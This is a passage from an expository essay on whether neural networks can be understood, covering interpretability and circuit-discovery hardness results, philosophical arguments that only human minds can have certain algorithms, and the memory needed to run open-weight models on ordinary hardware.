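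### What experts could find out

Florian Boge, another philosopher, distinguished opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. A network can be opaque in one way and not the other. Nanda and colleagues, for example, worked out what their network had learned and then used that to study how it had learned. Boge's distinction leaves open whether either kind of opacity is permanent, but it helps in assessing the arguments that follow, because evidence that training is unpredictable does not necessarily show that the finished network is unintelligible.

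Müller comes closer to claiming a permanent limit. In what Müller calls "standard opacity", even the experts do not know how a system produces its output, and the term covers what they can know "even after research". Taken literally, this means "not understandable". However, Müller supports this mainly by saying that programmers build these systems without knowing how they work, which describes only the present. Müller also makes the much weaker claim that this kind of opacity "cannot be easily relieved".

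Müller's argument for a permanent limit, made under the heading of "deep opacity", is about data. Nobody can guarantee that anonymous medical records will stay anonymous, because someone may later combine them with other records or invent a better way to analyse them. The argument is convincing, but it is not evidence that the mechanism inside a network must remain unknown.

Müller argues that a person who is refused a credit card usually wants a justification as well as a cause. This point would hold even if researchers could explain every network. A complete account of the circuits might show exactly how the network reached its answer and still leave open whether a bank should refuse people on those grounds.

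### Full access to training

Stein and Raidl look at how networks learn. Anyone with the training program, the settings and the data has a complete and exact description of the process, which nobody has for the weather or an ecosystem. Yet researchers still struggle to explain much of what happens during training, including grokking, so the difficulty cannot be due to a lack of access.

Nguyen (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, makes a related point in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Because a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, its equations can't misdescribe it in the way a physicist's equations may misdescribe a physical object. Nguyen concludes that the limits of prediction come mostly from how hard networks are to understand. Researchers can predict some regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance, but these rarely carry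 over to new settings as the law of gravity does. Nguyen is describing the present state of the field, so "opaque" here means "not yet understood".

Stein and Raidl go further. They compare training to complex systems in nature and find three properties in both.

The first is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 4 and by one minus the number, then repeats the calculation on the result. Starting from 0.51, the tenth result is 0.530, but starting from 0.52, it is 0.996. They cite a 2015 experiment as evidence that training behaves similarly. In it, a network learned its task with one method of choosing random starting weights and failed with another that differed in only one setting.

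The second property is feedback. When training adjusted one weight in the exclusive-or network, the size of the step depended on the output, which in turn depended on the other weights. In real training every weight changes at each step, and each change affects how the others change next. Researchers have no manageable formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network will develop, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. According to Stein and Raidl, this has led to familiar problems, such as experiments biased towards the result the researchers hoped for and findings that others can't reproduce.

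The third is sensitivity to context, here meaning the training data and their order. In one experiment, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice. After training on the altered set, the network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that the opacity of learning comes from the structure of training, not from lack of access or the limits of human minds. They argue that removing the three properties would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity "may be irreducible".

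The argument supports a weaker conclusion than that. The comparison with sensitive natural systems is loose, as Stein and Raidl partly acknowledge, because the method of choosing a network's starting weights matters more than their exact values, and engineers control the method. More importantly, a process can be well understood and still be hard to predict. In the population example, mathematicians know why the process behaves as it does and have an exact formula for the result after n steps, sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x), where x is the starting number. But they still can't predict the hundredth result from a starting number rounded to three decimal places.

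Stein and Raidl themselves mention that a coarser description of training might work, in the same way that two fairly simple equations describe how fox and rabbit populations rise and fall, though nobody can write a useful formula for the life of each animal. Nanda and colleagues had some success with a coarser description when they explained grokking in a tiny network by tracking a few frequencies. Their explanation is an example of what Stein and Raidl suspect may be out of reach.

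### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a separate argument, about the finished network, in their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They argue that large models, like other complex systems, have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections between them, and show patterns that no small group of parts would show. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. On this view, researchers who hope to explain a model by its neurons and circuits are studying it at the wrong level.

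Their most interesting argument is that any short explanation of an advanced model will leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. The omissions will tend to be the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the ones that matter for safety.

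Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite two setbacks in the field. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one ability of a model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a human could understand. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they took one parking space and not the next.

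They are best read as arguing that models cannot be understood from the bottom up, not that models are beyond understanding. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds such patterns and strengthens or weakens them to change how a model behaves. Hendrycks helped to develop it, which may have influenced the recommendation.

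The choice between bottom-up and top-down explanation is less stark than the essay suggests, because other sciences explain complex systems at several levels and connect them. A weather forecast uses pressure, temperature and wind, and physicists can explain pressure and temperature by the motion of molecules. Mechanistic interpretability also works at more than one level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that anyone who searches for a circuit must first decide what to treat as its smallest part, which need not be a neuron. The formula that Nanda and colleagues found describes hundreds of neurons at once. However, the freedom to choose a level also means that different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

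The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because a network can be much bigger than it needs to be. For example, a short formula can replace most of the network that adds modulo 113. Engineers could have built something far smaller, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, but training did not. The size of a file limits how complicated its contents can be, but they may be much simpler than that limit.

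Language models are a harder case because they store more facts than a paragraph could list. But an account of how a model recalls landmarks need not name them all, just as people can understand how an encyclopedia is organised without memorising it. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. ARC's researchers understood the main idea behind their 432-parameter network but could not account for most of its neurons. If that is typical, a network's main procedure may be easier to explain than the rest of what it does.

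Some researchers think the work is possible but would be enormous. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argued that people could fully interpret neural networks, and even reverse-engineer them, with about as much effort as biological ones would take. Experiments on artificial networks are certainly quicker and more exact, but biologists have studied nervous systems for well over a century and are nowhere near finished, so the comparison is rather discouraging. The paper also conceded that most mechanistic work had been on small or toy models, while the leading models were growing much faster.

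### Why finding circuits is computationally hard

The arguments so far rest on analogy, definition or experience. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) instead offer proofs about how quickly the work of finding a circuit must grow as the network grows, whatever the method. Their results are about multilayer perceptrons, which are built from layers like those in the exclusive-or example. Transformers contain such layers, so the results are also relevant to attempts to find circuits of individual neurons in language models.

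Adolfi and colleagues define a circuit as any subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit without neuron B is sufficient for the input (0, 1), because B is inactive there. It is not sufficient for all inputs, because without B the network gives the wrong output for (1, 1).

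A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to try one by one. But some problems with just as many candidates can be solved quickly, such as finding the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns, so the number of subsets alone does not make finding a small circuit hard. To prove that it is hard, Adolfi and colleagues show that any method that always finds small circuits quickly could also quickly solve problems already known to be hard.

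One of their proofs uses friendships. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all know each other, and Dan knows only Cara. The question is whether some three people all know each other. The proof turns this into a network with ten neurons:

- One input neuron, set to 1, switches on four neurons that stand for the four people.
- Four more neurons stand for the four friendships. Each is on only if the neurons for both friends are on.
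- One output neuron is on only if at least three friendship neurons are on.

The whole network outputs 1, and the task is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that does the same. The input and output neurons take up two of the eight places. At least three friendship neurons have to be on, which leaves room for at most three people. Three friendships among three people means they all know each other, so the only circuit that works is the one for Ann, Ben and Cara.

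The same construction works for thousands of people and for groups of any size. Finding such groups is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding small sufficient circuits is therefore NP-hard too.

Adolfi and colleagues classified many such tasks. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but its solutions are quick to check. In the coNP classes, a counterexample is quick to check instead. The class Σ₂ᵖ is thought to be harder still.

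| Task | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a limited set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited set of neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
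| Check that ablating a few neurons from a given set never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Fast | Open |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Fast | Open |

For most of the hard tasks, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast approximation methods that always come close to the smallest possible set.

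### What the proofs assume

The hardness results in the table are theorems, but they rule out fast methods only if P and NP are different. Nearly all computer scientists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, every hard task in the table would have a fast method.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Refuting that hypothesis would not change the table.

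Another group of results depends instead on the assumption that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different. Under this assumption, Adolfi and colleagues proved that restrictions such as using a network with few layers or looking for a small circuit do not, in general, make circuits easy to find. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the two classes are different, so refuting the hypothesis would remove one argument for the assumption but would not show that the classes are the same.

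### From the worst case to trained networks

If P and NP differ, no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. The proof requires only that some networks are hard to analyse, and it uses networks whose weights were chosen by hand to encode friendship puzzles. It does not show that any network produced by training is hard to analyse, let alone that most are.

Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training a network of just three neurons is NP-complete, yet engineers now train networks with billions of parameters, partly because they accept a good network when they can't find the best one. Adolfi and colleagues themselves note that several of their NP-complete tasks could be translated into logic problems, which existing solvers handle reasonably well.

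Adolfi and colleagues still doubt that trained networks are much easier to analyse than the worst case. Existing methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour, or find circuits that stop matching the network on new inputs, and the researchers take this as a sign that the hardness is real. It may be, but the same failures would occur if the methods were crude or if the behaviours had no small circuit to find. Settling the question would require studying what structure trained weights usually have, which the researchers recommend.

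Their results are more useful as a guide to what automated methods are likely to find. A well-known method from 2023 removes parts of a network one at a time and leaves out those that make little difference. It is fast, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit reliably. It is well suited to the last task in the table, finding a working circuit with one essential part. The rest of that circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, and the circuit may fail on untested inputs. Later work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), looks for automated methods with provable guarantees.

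Finding the smallest circuit is also a different task from understanding a network, because a list of the neurons that matter does not explain what they compute. Nanda and colleagues recognised a pattern, guessed the algorithm and tested the guess, without searching through the subsets of their 512 neurons. No theorem about searching for circuits rules out this approach for a larger network, though nothing guarantees a pattern to notice.

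## The claim that only human minds can have such algorithms

On the human-only position, neural networks themselves are limited, not just what people can find out about them. Taken literally, this position is close to a contradiction. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps, and any general-purpose computer can follow any such list, given enough time and memory. If human abilities come from algorithms, a machine can in principle run those algorithms too.

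The best-known defenders of the position hold something subtler. Their arguments support four different theses:

- Human mathematical insight does not come from an algorithm at all.
- A machine could run the right program, but running a program is not understanding.
- Nobody can capture skilled human conduct in a formal model.
- A suitable algorithm exists, but no method of learning from human behaviour could find it in a realistic time.

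### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, machines and Gödel* that every consistent machine capable of arithmetic therefore cannot prove some formula "which we can see to be true", and concluded that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

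Penrose's version is about computer programs that never stop. The logician Solomon Feferman examined it closely in a review, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). The argument starts by giving every program a number, and then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a mathematician works out which programs never stop by following some algorithm, A. Given the number of a program and an input, A stops only if it has established that the program would run for ever on that input.
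2. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never gets this wrong.
3. Give A the same number twice, once as the program and once as the input. Used this way, A needs only one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program k.
4. Now use k as that number. If A stops, it has established that program k runs for ever on input k. But that is the very computation that has just stopped. A sound algorithm can't make this mistake, so A does not stop.
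5. Program k therefore does run for ever on input k, and A never establishes it.
6. The mathematician knows that A is sound, follows the reasoning above, and so knows that program k runs for ever on input k.
7. The mathematician knows something that A cannot establish, so A was not the mathematician's algorithm. The same reasoning rules out every other algorithm.

Steps 3 to 5 are standard mathematics that goes back to Alan Turing. The dispute is about step 6. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a person can prove only that, if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Feferman gives the theorem showing that the machine can prove this conditional too. But a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. A person does better than the machine only by knowing that the system is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not provide that knowledge.

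There are good reasons to doubt that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent. A program that captured everything a mathematician can work out would be enormous, and someone given a copy might be unable to tell whether it was sound. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from principles that seemed to be plain logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

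Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds a second argument in Penrose's book that he considers much more interesting. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a program. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary. The argument assumes that some system F captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, even though F′ is supposed to include everything I can know if I am F. Penrose concludes that I am not F. Chalmers instead blames the premise "I know that I am sound", which leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer.

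Penrose's argument does support a more modest conclusion, that if human reasoning is an algorithm, then either it is unsound or people can't know both which algorithm it is and that it is sound. That would be a surprising limit on self-knowledge, but a machine could have the same limit. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, maintains that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine, and adds that Gödel thought so too. Feferman's verdict is especially telling because he found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible and wanted Penrose's conclusion to be true, yet the argument did nothing to strengthen his belief in it.

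### Running a program and understanding

In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, John Searle assumes that a machine can give convincing answers in Chinese. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside take for the answers of a Chinese speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle argues that if the man does not understand Chinese by running the program, no computer does so merely by running it, since a computer has nothing that the man lacks.

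Searle had hand-written programs in mind, but his argument applies just as directly to neural networks. The rulebook would be a list of weights with instructions for the arithmetic. A person can follow such a rulebook for the exclusive-or network without knowing what the network computes.

The usual objection, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, much like a computer's processor. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Searle argued that the man would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

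The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the system doesn't understand Chinese, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. It does not show that the system understands anything. The story also makes the task sound far easier than it would be. If the rulebook were a large language model, the man would need thousands of years to produce a single token, and few people have reliable intuitions about a system like that.

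Research on the insides of networks can't settle this disagreement. Even if researchers found features for Chinese words, traced the circuits that use them and confirmed every step by patching, Searle would regard the result as a more detailed account of symbol manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that understanding comes from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. He did not think that only humans can understand, since animals have brains too, and he allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

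The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, with "weak AI", the view that it only simulates one. Searle thought such a simulation could still help people study the mind, as a simulated storm helps them study the weather.

### Formal models of skilled conduct

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people mostly do not follow rules. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation on the road and relies on vast background knowledge of bodies, purposes and what matters. Nobody has listed this knowledge, and anyone who tried would need further rules for when each rule applies, then rules for applying those, without end.

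This was a strong criticism of the AI of the time, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. It is much weaker against neural networks, because nobody has to state what a skilled person knows to train them. Dreyfus recognised the difference but doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) extend the objection to trained networks and defend the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run a model, and that people can't obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment. They are materialists, but they think nobody could get the right equations and starting conditions for a brain, which they estimate has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.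 They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be impossible to compute if someone had both.

The technical part of their case is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected amount is about $13,000 because a few enormous winners pull up the average.

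Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so the situations a machine will meet differ from those in its training data. If they are right, low error in training does not guarantee low error in those new situations.

The gamble does not support so strong a conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but two lines of code model it exactly, and its rule never changes. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, so the claim of impossibility has to rest on some other property of those systems. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that the machine will fail. People, too, meet new situations with only past experience to go on. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to such situations "without any preparation", but evolution and years of childhood prepare them extensively.

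In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport makes a simpler objection, that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics and doesn't prove that other kinds of model could not work. He also notes that some of the experts on complex systems the book cites describe these systems as algorithmic. Finally, he asks why a machine would need to predict a conversation accurately to take part in one, since people can't do that either and still talk to each other.

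Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise a popular argument on the other side. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Some people infer that a large enough network must be able to imitate a person. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would ever find them.

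### Whether learning could find a human-like algorithm

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that training would not find them. Unlike Penrose, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it exists. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to find a human-like algorithm from examples of what people do in different situations, and they make her job much easier than any real engineer's:

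- Her data are free of errors, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for.
- She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her method only has to work with some small probability.
- The resulting algorithm only has to do slightly better than chance.

The last condition has an exact form. For a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show. A random choice is human-like with probability |Bₛ| / |B|. Dr Ingenia's algorithm, A, has to satisfy

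Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so chance is 1%. If a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and the margin is 1/n, an algorithm that is human-like 1.1% of the time is good enough.

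Van Rooij and colleagues call finding such an algorithm "AI-by-Learning", and they prove that it is intractable. Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. In this problem, someone receives a stream of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

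Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the labelled inputs several times and testing the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, the labels are unpredictable. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. The theorem assumes that even methods that use randomness can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

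Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who thinks one is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They apply this to single capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. They introduce their examples as human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any source that a fast program could imitate. Such sources include cryptographic functions, which are designed to scramble their inputs unpredictably. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this unpredictable, and much of it, such as following the rules when playing chess, is obviously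 more regular.

Guerzhoy supports the objection by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would also show that no method can learn to classify those photographs in a realistic time, although neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. The proof actually shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known for decades.

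Guerzhoy thinks it would be difficult to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including scrambling ones. People usually need pen and paper for such work, and if the data include their intermediate steps, the pattern may become much easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, networks designed for images learn from photographs so well partly because the networks' layout suits that kind of data.

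The objection succeeds, and it also limits the proofs about finding circuits, which Federico Adolfi also co-wrote. Language provides direct evidence too, since language models correctly choose the next token of human text far more often than a random choice from tens of thousands of tokens would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but they have not established that growth for human behaviour. Guerzhoy has not proved the opposite either, so whether learning can produce a fully human-like algorithm remains an empirical question.

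### Which theses a machine's performance could refute

Some of these theses predict that machines will fail at something, but Searle's does not, because his thought experiment begins with a machine that answers perfectly.

| Thesis | Failure it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose: insight is not an algorithm | Every machine misses some mathematical truth that people can see |
| Searle: running a program is not understanding | None |
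| Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model skilled conduct | Machines break down in unfamiliar situations |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: learning takes too long | Machines differ greatly from people in complex situations |

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence about the theses that predict a failure. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer checked, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that one of its models had found the core algorithm with no human input. In December another proof found by an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof checkers confirmed a formal version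 of it, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

These results make Penrose's view of mathematics much harder to believe. In its review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the London Review of Books took him to mean that no computer could even imitate the inputs and outputs of a human brain. Machines have now found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. The proofs don't count against his formal argument, which predicts only that each machine will miss something. A proof that a computer can check also belongs to a formal system, so a blind search through all possible proofs would have reached it eventually. The formal argument fails because of step 6, whatever AI has proved.

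The results are more awkward for Landgrebe and Smith. They dismiss much of the evidence for AI's abilities because models may have seen the test questions in training. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen those solutions before. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, although some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions and so made the scores too low. But no model could have memorised the answer to a mathematical question that nobody had answered. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material, and in mathematics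 that prediction has failed. They can still point out that their main claim is about open environments, such as a conversation or a busy street. Mathematics has fixed rules, so new proofs are weak evidence about such environments.

Van Rooij and colleagues include reasoning and problem-solving among the capacities that engineers cannot reproduce, and they say that AI's performance cannot scale up. The new proofs count against these claims but not against the theorem, which is about resembling people, because a model that quickly finds what experts had missed for decades is not behaving much like a person. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens van Rooij and colleagues' claim that learning would need an "astronomical" amount of resources in complex situations, because NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential growth and the hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting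 it.

### The same answers by different algorithms

Someone who no longer expects machines to fail can still make the weaker claim that machines get the same answers in a different way. This is quite plausible, because many algorithms can often do the same task. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting a list, such as 3, 2, 1. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so the list becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and puts it in its place among those before it, so the list becomes 2, 3, 1, then 1, 2, 3. Someone who saw only the sorted list couldn't tell which method produced it.

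In Rapaport's terms, one system simulates another if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same algorithm. Many AI researchers want only simulation, but psychologists who use neural networks as models of the mind need something closer to emulation. The two are easy to confuse. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field of AI has a long history of confusing its artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds.

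Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, trace this confusion to a change within connectionism, the view that intelligence emerges from many simple units interacting. Before about 2010, connectionists mostly used small networks to explore what followed from their theories. The connectionist James McClelland warned in 2009 that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation. Guest and Martin contrast this with a more recent tendency to treat prediction as the goal, and even as the main test of understanding. By that test, bubble sort would perfectly explain how a person using insertion sort orders a list, because it predicts every sorted list the person produces.

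Evidence from inside a network can be more informative, because it can reveal the intermediate steps. If people solve a problem by first working out some other quantity, researchers can look for that quantity in the network's activations and use patching to test whether the answer depends on it. They can also compare which cases are difficult for people and for the network. For example, people who used the Pizza algorithm for modular addition should hesitate when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. A language model's way of adding numbers may likewise be very different from the column method taught in school.

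Comparing a network's algorithm with a human one also requires knowing what people do, which is often harder to find out than what the network does. Researchers have much less access to a brain than to a network, and people differ from one another. Asked for 8 + 7, one person may remember the answer while another works out 8 + 2 + 5, so there may be no single human algorithm to compare with. The result also depends on how detailed the comparison is. A person and a network might share a general strategy but differ in every detail of how they carry it out, just as the Clock and the Pizza can be counted as two algorithms or as two versions of one.

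Even clear evidence that training had given a network a different algorithm from the one people use would not show that machines cannot run the human algorithm. Researchers can already compile hand-written programs into the weights of a transformer, so if psychologists ever wrote down the steps people use to add numbers or recognise a face, engineers could try to build a network that follows them.

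## Whether networks can be rebuilt and run on ordinary hardware

People can run or retrain a neural network without understanding it, but they need a big enough computer. In this section, "ordinary hardware" means anything a private person can buy or rent, from a laptop to a single server with eight data-centre graphics cards.

### How much memory a copy needs

A program that runs a language model normally keeps all the parameters in memory, because any of them may matter for the next token. The space they take up, in bytes, is

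parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 35 billion parameters needs 35 × 16 ÷ 8 = 70 GB of memory, more than any gaming graphics card has. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to 17.5 GB, which fits on a card with 24 GB. The remaining 6.5 GB is for the activations, including stored results for earlier tokens, which take up more memory as the text gets longer.

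A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so storing a model's weights in 4 bits each means rounding them. The usual method divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.3412 becomes 0.3. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 35-billion-parameter model to 19.7 GB. The result usually performs almost as well as the original, but it is a slightly different network, so someone who traces a circuit in the 4-bit version still has to check that the original contains it.

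The largest open-weight models are far too big to fit in the memory of one gaming graphics card, even after this rounding. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, since the next token may use a different 55 billion.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
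|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 0.06 GB |
| A model for a 24 GB card | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 202.5 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |

Ergo's parameters would fill 23 cards of 24 GB each, even at 4 bits.

### How far behind the best models a home computer is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The comparison ends in August 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

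Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. A possible example in its own data is Microsoft's Phi 4, which has about 15 billion parameters. Phi 4 scored 57.5% on the science test, against 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's rating was 85 points higher on LMArena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. With that gap, people would be expected to prefer GPT-4o's answer about 62% of the time.

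Open-weight models of any size have been closer to the frontier. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and measured how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best from the United States, Ergo, was 177. These figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

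The lag also depends on the task. In computer security, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model calculates. Setting the "temperature" to 0 turns this off, so the program always takes the most probable token. Yet people who send a model the same text several times at temperature 0 often get different answers. This is surprising if a network is only fixed arithmetic, and it casts some doubt on whether researchers can repeat a run exactly.

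The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but add far longer lists, so the total still depends slightly on the order.

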